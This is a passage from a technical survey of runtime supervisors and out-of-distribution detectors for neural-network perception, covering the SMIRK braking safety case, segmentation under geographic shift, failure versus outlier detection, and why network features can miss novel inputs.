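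The ranking of the supervisors was also unstable. In 2019 OpenMax beat the softmax baseline on most snapshots, but in 2021 it did worse than the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and outlier set. Henriksson and colleagues attribute the worse results to their use of OpenMax across all thresholds. ODIN beat the baseline with all four networks on Tiny ImageNet, but with only one on SVHN.

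On photographs, every combination of snapshot and supervisor still had to reject at least 37% of the inliers to reject 95% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers. Some of the study's coverage figures are puzzling. With equal numbers of inliers and outliers, and every outlier counted as an error, no supervisor can restore the network's original accuracy at more than 50% coverage. Yet the paper reports coverage of up to 52.9%. It attributes this to the supervisor also rejecting misclassified inliers, but that would lower coverage. Either some outliers must have been counted as correct or the target accuracy must have been lower than the original.

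### A safety case in a simulator, 2022

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system they built for a driving simulator. They wanted an open example that other researchers could inspect, and they stressed that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

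When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the supervisor, an autoencoder, compresses that part of the image by about 97% and then tries to rebuild it. Because the autoencoder learned only from training images, it should rebuild familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. It rejects the detection if the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels exceeds 0.004. A last check applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power. If the supervisor rejects it, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control.

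The supervisor is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues represented such objects with five basic shapes: spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. They used cylinders during development, including to set the supervisor's threshold, and kept cubes and pyramids for the final verification. The table gives the verification results for distances of up to 80 metres.

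| 158,066 images | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The supervisor rejected every cube and pyramid that had fooled the detector. Some of the other detections counted as false were real children far away, whom the detector had found but outlined too inaccurately. The risk among accepted detections fell from 0.22% to 0.015%. But the supervisor also discarded 2,762 correct detections, and the total number of errors rose from 540 to 2,995.

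Borg and colleagues accepted this because they judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking. They had also set limits in advance for both kinds of error. Without the supervisor, false detections occurred in 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. With it, the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the limit of 7%.

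Of the 2,762 new misses, 2,546 were images of a single figure, a male construction worker. The training images contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, but no construction worker. The detector alone still missed him only 54 times in about 69,000 images. With the supervisor in place, the misses rose to 2,600. The network had generalised to an unfamiliar appearance, but the supervisor rejected many of its correct answers.

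The supervisor's scores also could not separate cylinders from pedestrians at close range, probably because few training images showed people that near, so Borg and colleagues switched it off below 10 metres. They had first had it score the whole camera image. That looked promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, which fits the perfect fog result of 2019, but a cone or a sphere on the road changed the overall score too little, so they limited scoring to the region around the detected object.

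In tests of the full system, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a basic shape in the 13 scenarios that contained one. According to the safety case, the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within narrow operating conditions: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a speed of at most 70 km/h, and no more than one upright pedestrian. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation contains only what they put in it, which greatly limits the variety of things that could be mistaken for a pedestrian. SMIRK's safety argument holds only while the environment stays the same, whereas the 2019 hypothesis concerns environments that change after training.

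### Can one learned component vouch for another?

SMIRK's supervisor is itself a neural network. In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues had already asked whether using one deep-learning component to supervise another improves safety, and called the problem a "catch-22". They replied that redundancy is common in safety engineering, and that two components that do similar jobs can protect each other if engineers implement them independently. They left the question open and suggested exploring all the options.

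The reply depends heavily on the supervisor's errors being independent of the network's. If a network errs on 1% of inputs and an independent supervisor misses 1% of those errors, one error gets through per 10,000 inputs. If both fail on the same unusual inputs, as many as 100 get through. SMIRK's detector and autoencoder have different designs and tasks, which helps, but they were trained on the same simulated pedestrians and so share the gaps in that data. A supervisor that uses the classifier's outputs is even less independent. VGG16 and its supervisor failed together on random noise because the supervisor's only input was the same activations that led to the network's error.

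Redundancy can also help after a rejection. Henriksson describes a 2021 experiment on partly hidden pedestrians in real street images, in which performance improved when additional networks took over after the supervisor rejected a detection. A rejected input therefore need not always go to a driver or a simpler system, although the additional networks are themselves learned components that need checking.

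### Street scenes from other places, 2023

The 2023 driving study came closest to what the hypothesis describes. Henriksson and colleagues took three existing networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, and tested them on images from elsewhere. The networks perform semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one built on a large network, ResNet101, and one on a small network, MobileNet-v2. The supervisor was the pixel-level version of the Mahalanobis score, computed on the network's class outputs.

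Risk is defined differently in this study, as one minus the "intersection over union", which is the area where the prediction and the correct label agree divided by the total area that either covers. Suppose a car occupies 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly. The two areas together cover 120 pixels, so the intersection over union is 67% and the risk is 33%, even though only 20% of the marked pixels are wrong.

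Henriksson and colleagues tested the networks against their illustrative safety requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. The requirement applies only to the network, and they expect a full perception system to face stricter ones. The table shows the coverage possible at 15% risk.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation (Germany) | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
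| KITTI-360, training part (Karlsruhe) | 94.6% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360, validation part (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, USA | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

All three networks met the requirement on Cityscapes, and five of the six results on KITTI-360 also met it. None met it on A2D2 or BDD100K. On BDD100K's American images, a supervisor would have had to reject more than 99% of the pixels to stay within 15% risk.

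The supervisor still reduced errors in those places. Rejecting half of the pixels lowered the risk of the best network on BDD100K, DeepLab with ResNet, from about 43% to 28.6%. On A2D2, the same network's risk fell from 31% to 15.2%, just above the 15% limit. If that limit had been promised based on the German results, the risk in America would have been almost twice as high as promised, even with half of the pixels rejected.

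Part of the reason is that the networks made more mistakes on the foreign images, and part is that the distance became worse at telling correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones. Its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images, 0.61 to 0.73 on the American ones, and as low as 0.54 on the Israeli ones, which is little better than guessing. Accuracy on Cityscapes was also a poor basis for choosing a network, since PSPNet was the most accurate there but the DeepLab version with ResNet beat it on every other collection.

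With PSPNet, stricter rejection sometimes increased the risk. On several test sets, the pixels with the smallest distances were wrong more often than those with somewhat larger distances. Henriksson and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, in which the supervisor rejects an overconfident network's correct predictions and keeps wrong ones. They suggest that a safety requirement could forbid such increases. Someone who tightened the threshold as a precaution in a new city would have increased the risk without noticing.

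A car could not use the thresholds in this study. For every image, Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in that image, then averaged the results. They call this infeasible online and regard the outcome as the supervisor's best possible performance. It may not be the best possible, because a fixed threshold could reject a scene when all of it looks foreign, and one that adapts to each image cannot. More importantly, they used each collection's labels to find the point of 15% risk. The results on KITTI-360 therefore show that a suitable threshold existed, but not whether anyone could have set it beforehand from Cityscapes alone.

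Henriksson and colleagues treat a test set as familiar if some threshold meets the requirement and as an outlier set if none does. By that definition a supervisor always passes on familiar data, so the pass marks in the table are not separate evidence that the supervisor recognises familiar places.

Some of the decline came more from how the datasets were recorded and labelled than from the streets they show. Some of the cameras in BDD100K don't face straight ahead. A2D2 divides some classes more finely, for instance by separating drivable cobblestone from normal street, and Henriksson and colleagues suspect that ignoring this hurt the results more than they had expected. Such labelling differences are a concept shift, which the supervisor cannot detect. But they can't explain the whole decline, because BDD100K, which had the worst results, uses the same classes as Cityscapes.

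### What the automotive standards ask for

Carmakers would have to fit a supervisor into existing safety standards. One such standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and its part on software lists 75 techniques for reducing risk. According to Henriksson, at the strictest safety level roughly two thirds of the techniques either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting.

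A newer standard, ISO 21448, fits the problem better. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a detector misclassifies an object. Its process aims to reduce the number of unsafe situations, especially unidentified ones. Henriksson and colleagues argued in 2019 that developers who follow this process for a car's camera system should end up with a safety requirement for a supervisor, though the standard itself does not prescribe how good a supervisor must be. Henriksson counts 103 methods in the standard for finding and reducing risk, and says that it gives guidance on which methods to apply but not on how to evaluate a safety measure for a deep network.

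In 2023 he said the same of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that was then in preparation. ISO published it in December 2024, so he was not judging the final text.

Henriksson proposes using the risk-coverage curve to provide the missing connection between such standards and the network. In his example, PSPNet on its training images could reach a risk of 5% if the supervisor reduced coverage to 62%. No threshold could bring the risk down to 2%. Engineers who needed 2% would have to relax the requirement, improve the network or restrict where the car may drive itself. The curve makes that choice explicit, but only for the images used to compute it.

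## Do the scores pick out wrong predictions, or only unfamiliar inputs?

Many of the scores described so far measure how far an input lies from the training data, whereas the 2019 hypothesis is about wrong predictions. Networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so a supervisor that detects one will often detect the other. But a network can fail on a familiar input or succeed on an unfamiliar one. The table compares two imaginary supervisors, one that detects every outlier and one that detects every error.

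| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Both accept | Outlier detector accepts, error detector rejects |
| Unfamiliar input | Outlier detector rejects, error detector accepts | Both reject |

Researchers call the second supervisor's task failure detection or misclassification detection.

### What a perfect outlier detector gets wrong

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference by brightening CIFAR-10 test images in steps. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% after the first step, 55.2% after the second and 37.9% after the third.

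Suppose a supervisor receives the 10,000 originals and the 10,000 copies from the first step. The network gets 630 originals and 1,960 copies wrong. A perfect outlier detector rejects every copy, which stops 1,960 of the 2,590 errors but also discards 8,040 correct answers. Risk falls from 13% to 6.3% at 50% coverage. A perfect error detector would accept the 87% of images that the network gets right and reject the rest.

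It is also debatable whether the slightly brightened copies are outliers. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training images are indisputably inliers, so anyone who builds a test set of outliers has to choose how different an image must be to count as one. Errors are easier to define, although a picture of a dog may no longer deserve the label "dog" once very strong brightening has washed it out.

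To find out how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect outlier detector in 54 scenarios, using three training collections, nine outlier sets for each collection, and two networks. A third of the outlier sets contained new classes, a third contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and a third contained adversarial images. With new classes, every rejection was justified, but the detector still caught less than 93% of the errors in at least half of those scenarios because the network also misclassified inliers. With the other two kinds of outlier, it missed more errors and rejected many correct predictions.

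Which supervisor looks best also depends on whether the test is catching errors or catching outliers. Guérin and colleagues compared six real supervisors, including the softmax baseline, energy and the Mahalanobis score. Outside-the-Box, which rejects any input whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching outliers. The researchers set the other methods' thresholds to the best value for each test, which a designer could not do without knowing the correct answers.

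Guérin and colleagues also improved the results slightly, without outlier data, by building the boxes without the training images that the network misclassified. A network usually misclassifies only a few of these images, 127 out of 50,000 in one case. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68%. OpenMax and the pixel-level Mahalanobis score already leave out misclassified training data.

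Dario and colleagues apply the same distinction to aircraft landing systems and treat outlier detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors. They use Guérin and colleagues' term "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that the network cannot handle acceptably. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead uses the term for images that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's output is known to rely. Checking for this could catch an ordinary-looking image that yields a confident answer without the usual evidence, but not an image that activates the right features and still leads to a wrong answer.

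### The softmax baseline against specialised methods

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found the same mismatch across several fields of research. Separate groups of researchers were working on outlier detection, misclassification detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation. All of them said they wanted to catch a classifier's failures, but they rarely compared their methods. Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements for a fair comparison:

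- One measure should apply to every method and take into account how the method affects the classifier itself.
- The tests should cover a wide and realistic variety of causes of failure.
- If there is a classifier, the tests should count its actual errors instead of outliers.

The first requirement matters because some methods change how the network is trained, which changes the errors it makes. ConfidNet adds a second network that learns to predict the probability of the true class. Its AUROC for detecting errors on familiar CIFAR-100 images was 0.889. A rival method, which runs the network 50 times with some units randomly switched off and averages the softmax values, had a lower AUROC of 0.875. But its network classified 75.5% of the images correctly, compared with 73.3% for ConfidNet's.

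Jaeger and colleagues therefore used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. They multiplied it by 1,000, so a value of 70 means an average risk of 7%. The averaging method scored 67.0 and ConfidNet 72.7, so the averaging method accepted fewer wrong predictions on average, even though it was worse at ranking errors.

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), wildlife photographs (iWildCam), medical images (CAMELYON-17) and a regrouped part of ImageNet (BREEDS). The covariate shifts included 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, images from other sites, and unseen sub-classes, such as a new breed of a known animal. The new classes came from other collections or were held out of training. They compared 12 scores on convolutional networks, the traditional design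 for images, and nine on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They tuned the methods only on familiar images, which fits the 2019 condition.

The table shows the AURC of the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis score on the vision transformer.

| Training collection and test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
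| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| BREEDS, unseen sub-classes | 105 | 159 |
| CAMELYON-17, other sites | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| SVHN, held-out digits | 147 | 124 |
| SVHN, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Softmax was better in every row without new classes, often by a wide margin. The Mahalanobis score was better in three of the four rows with new classes. AURC values in those four rows are high partly because every outlier counts as an error. In the test with new classes from CIFAR-10, only 45.2% of the predictions were correct, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 189. The AURC was 49 above that minimum for softmax and 30 above it for the Mahalanobis score.

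Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, though some did better on particular datasets. On the medical images, ConfidNet's AURC (lower is better) was half that of softmax on familiar data (5.04 against 10.1) and slightly lower at other sites (132 against 143). But on familiar wildlife photographs, its AURC was more than twice that of softmax. A developer who knew only the published results on datasets that suited a method could easily have chosen one that did worse than softmax.

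Earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of a rounding error. With the usual 32-bit numbers, a computer rounds softmax values very close to 1 to exactly 1, so it can no longer rank the images with those values. On CIFAR-10, switching the vision transformer's calculation to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

Newer studies still find softmax hard to beat. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, compared scores on networks that recognise human actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. Softmax had a clearly lower AURC than energy or the largest logit on three of four datasets (46.3 against 66.5 and 63.9 on the largest), and the three scores were almost equal on the fourth. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) adopts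 Jaeger and colleagues' broader task, in which a supervisor should accept correct predictions under covariate shift and reject errors of every kind. It finds outlier detection methods poorly suited to that task.

### What stored training data adds to confidence

These results cast some doubt on part of the 2019 hypothesis. Softmax is a characteristic of the network, but it uses no stored training data. Even if softmax is the best score when used alone, the training set might still improve it by supplying information it lacks.

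In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) looked for such information under ImageNet shifts. They argue that the features can contain information the softmax score misses, because the score compresses them all into one number. For any given input, a small change to the features affects the score most along one direction in feature space and has practically no effect at right angles to it. One of their networks has 768 features, so its score barely responds to small changes in 767 independent directions.

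Distances in feature space respond to those changes, but on their own they were worse than the softmax baseline at finding errors. Averaged over 77 shifted test sets, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.854 on a vision transformer. The nearest-neighbour score had 0.494 and the Mahalanobis score 0.423, both no better than guessing. On another network, ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.807, compared with 0.853 for softmax.

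Shin and Kim found that ordinary feature distances mostly repeat what softmax already captures, namely how clearly the input belongs to one class rather than another. Their own supervisor, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features of training images vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance from the new input to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the softmax value into percentiles, s_r and s_m, relative to correctly classified validation images, and combines them:

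S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

A low S marks a prediction as doubtful. The weight w came from labelled, unshifted validation images and ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so softmax confidence always counted for more than typicality. With w = 0.9, an input at the 50th percentile for confidence but the 1st for typicality has an S of −1.08, the same as an input at the 34th percentile for both.

CANARY did at least as well as softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set, judged by AURC after subtracting the part due to the network's accuracy. It improved the average AUROC by 0.001 on the vision transformer and by 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4, where softmax was weakest. So the training data helped consistently, but only a little.

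All the numerical settings came from unshifted data or were fixed in advance. However, Shin and Kim justify the comparison with the predicted class partly by results on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs that was also one of the test sets. Some knowledge of the shifts may therefore have influenced the design. ObjectNet, which they held out, showed the same pattern of gains. They acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a confident error on an input that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

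### Predicting crashes from unfamiliar scenes

Outlier detection did better in a driving simulator. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tested whether unfamiliar camera images can predict that a car is about to crash or leave the road. Its monitoring system, SelfOracle, learns from images of normal driving and, like SMIRK's, uses reconstruction error as its anomaly score. It averages the score over several frames so that one odd image does not set off an alarm. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a standard model for positive, skewed quantities, to the errors from normal driving and chose the value that 5% of normal images should exceed.

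They ran 72 simulations with three steering networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and in darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a success only if SelfOracle raised it in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table shows the results for five ways of reconstructing the image, each with a target of 5% false alarms.

| Reconstruction method | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal | False alarms, altered |
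|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Recurrent network | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The best version of SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, though it was trained without any failures or bad-weather images. It also raised no alarm in 88% of the safe windows in altered conditions, whereas a perfect outlier detector would have raised one in all of them. SelfOracle's score is graded, and in these simulations both the reconstruction error and the danger tended to grow as the weather got worse. An outlier score can therefore help predict errors if it rises as errors become more likely.

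The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal driving, but the detailed results do not support that combination. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the same version predicted only 56% of failures, with 0.2% false alarms in normal driving and 5.2% in altered conditions. At the looser threshold, only 28% of its alarms in altered conditions came before an actual failure. Stocco and colleagues also caution that the altered tracks contained anomalies almost continuously, which may explain why SelfOracle could still predict failures up to six seconds ahead.

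The share of failures predicted varied greatly with the reconstruction method. The recurrent network and the variational autoencoder had nearly the same AUROC, but at their thresholds the recurrent network predicted 10% of failures and the variational autoencoder 77%. A designer could have suspected a problem with the recurrent network from normal driving, because it raised no false alarms when the target rate was 5%. The deep autoencoder missed 44% of the failures, but its false-alarm rate in normal driving was close to the target and so gave no sign of a problem. A designer would have needed the simulated failures to choose between the methods.

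SelfOracle uses only camera images, not the internals of the steering network. Its success supports the half of the hypothesis about training data, at least for a simulator in which the researchers made conditions steadily worse. The test included few ordinary errors on familiar roads, because the researchers had trained the steering networks to complete several laps in normal conditions without a failure.

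### Looking for errors in the activations

A designer can also train a detector on the network's activations, using examples of correct and wrong predictions. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that answer questions about images. Its probes, small classifiers that predict from the hidden activations whether the answer is right, had a higher AUROC than the model's output confidence in 7 of 12 combinations of model and task. The gains were largest with LLaVA, while with PaliGemma, confidence was about as good or better on two tasks.

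*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) reports a much larger advantage. The paper treats the activations in successive layers as a signal and measures spectral drift, which is how much the signal's frequencies change from layer to layer. A small recurrent network combines frequency measurements with other statistics from five points in the classifier, a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The recurrent network's AUROC for detecting errors averaged 79.0% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. The usual confidence scores had AUROCs between 50% and 56%.

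Spectral drift averaged 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones, a reported difference of 0.16 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, that difference would give an AUROC of only about 54.5%. The difference is statistically significant across 10,000 images, but it is little help in judging any single image. Removing the frequency component from the detector raised its AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8% in one run, although Arunan J warns that the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

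The three runs averaged 79.0%, but their individual scores were 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. They differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. A developer installs one trained detector, and one of these three did no better than chance. Three runs are far too few to estimate how often that happens, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 1% to 91%.

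Arunan J suggests training several detectors and combining them. A developer could test each one on labelled familiar images and discard any that fail, but this test would not show which of the remaining detectors will still work when conditions change.

Arunan J first trained the detector on correct and wrong predictions from the validation set, then added rotated, shifted and noisy images, and later adversarial ones. The reported AUROC comes from unaltered CIFAR-10 images in the validation set, and the paper describes no separate part of that set for testing. The high AUROC may therefore partly reflect images that the detector had already seen. It also doesn't measure performance under distribution shift, which the paper gives as its motivation. Even a test on rotated or noisy images would not have shown how the detector handles unforeseen conditions, because the designer chose those alterations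 for training.

The weak results for confidence scores are also hard to explain. Arunan J reports an AUROC of 50.5% for softmax and attributes this to the task being hard, because correct and wrong predictions come from the same distribution. But Jaeger and colleagues tested softmax on the same task and collection, with a network of almost the same accuracy, and found 93.7%. If that figure is typical, the spectral detector's average is well below the baseline it was meant to beat. Its large reported advantage is probably due more to a faulty or unusual baseline than to the activations.

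### When outliers and errors coincide

Defenders of outlier detection can reply that much of this criticism does not apply to new classes. The network's answer is always wrong when an input belongs to a class it was not trained on, so accepting such an input is always an error and rejecting it never discards a correct answer. Guérin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, and Jaeger and colleagues found that specialised outlier scores did best on new classes, especially those from very different collections.

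Jaeger and colleagues partly accept this point. In their tests with new classes, they left out the inliers that the network had misclassified, to keep the focus on the new classes. A supervisor in use has to deal with those errors too.

How much of the problem the reply covers depends on how common new classes are. If π is the share of inputs from new classes and e is the network's error rate on familiar inputs, the share of all errors that a perfect outlier detector would catch is

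π / (π + (1 − π)e)

With e = 8%, the detector would catch 93% of errors if half of the inputs came from new classes, 58% if a tenth did, and only 11% if a hundredth did. Testing on equal numbers of inliers and outliers therefore makes outlier detection look much more effective than it would be where new classes are rare.

Errors on new classes may still deserve special attention. A network can learn to classify a blurred pedestrian correctly, but however well it is trained, it has no correct answer for an object outside its list of classes. A supervisor that detects such objects would catch errors that better accuracy cannot prevent, though detecting them is difficult when their features overlap with those of known classes.

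## Why can a network's features fail to show that an input is new?

Suppose a network has learned to tell cars from trucks and is then shown a dog. Training adjusted its features to separate cars from trucks and did not reward features that separate dogs from both. If the features that mark a truck also respond to the dog, the network may label the dog a truck with high confidence.

Li and colleagues use this example to argue that most outlier detectors measure the wrong thing. Feature-based scores measure how unusual an input's features are, and logit-based scores measure the network's uncertainty among the known classes. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They think no new scoring formula can fix this, because the network may never have represented what makes the input new. That would be a serious problem for the 2019 hypothesis, at least for supervisors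 that rely on a classifier's internals.

### Features that training does not reward

To test the argument, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs and scored them with the Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. The plot shows only the two directions of greatest variation, so dogs and cats might still differ in others. In a second test, a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as it was about trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

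*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors recognise novelty by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones. If so, they would miss a new class that shares many features with a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

Training can also shrink information that the network started with. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied networks trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite pictures or tissue samples. Every satellite picture shares a viewpoint and a type of sensor, so these properties can't help tell a forest from a river, and training does little to preserve them. The variation of the features has two parts:

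Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

With C classes, the differences between class means span at most C − 1 directions. If training shrinks the variation within classes to almost nothing, the features vary in only those few directions. In six of the eight collections, the effective number of directions was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features.

Yang and colleagues prove that this can prevent a nearest-neighbour score from distinguishing outliers from inliers. Let ε be the difference between the two groups within the main directions, and let δ² be an upper bound on the average squared length of both groups' features outside those directions. The distributions of the two groups' scores then differ by at most ε + 4δ², so if both terms are small, no threshold separates the groups well.

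Traces of the missing information survived. In 38 of 40 data splits, outliers had more energy outside the main directions than inliers did. This fits the small but consistent gains from Shin and Kim's CANARY, which measures distance after removing the directions of greatest variation.

### What an oracle can and cannot prove

Even when the Mahalanobis score performs poorly, the features may contain the necessary information, and another score might detect outliers better. To test this, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled inlier and outlier features. A designer who doesn't know the outliers could not build one. They tested it on held-out features from four ImageNet networks, using three outlier sets: ImageNet-OOD (classes missing from ImageNet), Textures, and iNaturalist (nature photographs). On the harder sets, the oracle also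 failed to separate inliers and outliers cleanly.

They call one minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error, which they say no feature-based method can remove, but it is only a practical limit for linear readouts of one layer. It does not rule out better results from other readouts, earlier layers or a separate model of the image. A linear classifier can only add up weighted features. If some feature were 0 for every inlier and either −5 or 5, equally often, for outliers, a linear readout of it would have an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance from 0 would separate the groups perfectly. The Mahalanobis score isn't linear either, so it could in principle beat the oracle.

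*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness. The detectors had to recognise types of material that the training data had left out. Their average AUROCs over 264 combinations of task, network and shift ranged from 0.496 to 0.531. A linear probe trained on labelled inliers and outliers averaged only 0.543, and it exceeded 0.55 in 16.4% of the combinations. In the rest, better scoring formulas would probably not help much. But Yu and colleagues caution that their probes, which included a small neural network, may miss some of the information in the features.

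Features can also contain the information needed to recognize a new input, yet detectors fitted only to familiar inputs can miss it. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a text classifier was tested on posts about Mac hardware, a topic held out of its training. Detectors fitted only to familiar posts had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60, while a linear classifier trained with outlier labels reached 0.88.

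Balachandran calls this work complementary to that of Li and colleagues, but it also gives reason for caution about tests that seem to support their findings. On a collection of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos. The network had trained on memos, and they were still among the detector's inliers, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The plain Mahalanobis score reached 0.937, not far below the linear reader's 0.985.

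### Too many directions to choose from

Even when the features contain the information needed to tell that an input is new, a distance computed over all of them can obscure it. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with variance 1, and the outliers differ from the inliers by three standard deviations in one of them. The distance from the inlier mean along that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. Over all 512 features, an inlier's squared distance averages 512, with a standard deviation of about 32. The shift adds only 9 to that average, so the AUROC falls to about 0.58.

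To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues pooled inlier and outlier features and found the directions in which they varied most. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC for the outliers being tested. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

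A designer could not have made that choice, because it depended on the test outliers. The choice also did not transfer from one kind of outlier to another. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD on one vision transformer made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Methods that estimate the irrelevant directions from inliers alone improved the transformers' detection little or not at all.

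### Two kinds of doubt

Logit-based scores can also fail to separate uncertainty about which known label applies from uncertainty about whether any does. A network might give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each for a picture that shows both animals, but it might give the same probabilities for a picture of a chair, where the uncertainty should be about whether any label applies.

Many ordinary ImageNet photographs fit several labels, such as a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images, and the networks' predictions were clearly less certain for them than for other inliers. The AUROC for separating these images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Rejecting such an image is a false alarm for an outlier detector, though it may still prevent an error.

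The reverse case is more dangerous. A ResNet-50 was often highly confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, and all the logit-based scores performed close to chance. Li and colleagues then tested 14 networks on the three outlier sets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of inliers, the softmax baseline accepted 66.5% of outliers on average, and the largest logit, entropy and energy also accepted over 60%.

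They report similar failures for BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, it accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may have judged many of those examples correctly.

Another proposal is to measure how uncertain the network's weights are, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. More training data reduces that uncertainty but does not make unknown classes less likely to appear. In a three-class experiment by Li and colleagues, detection got worse as the training set grew and approached the performance of an ordinary network.

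### Larger networks, broader training and other layers

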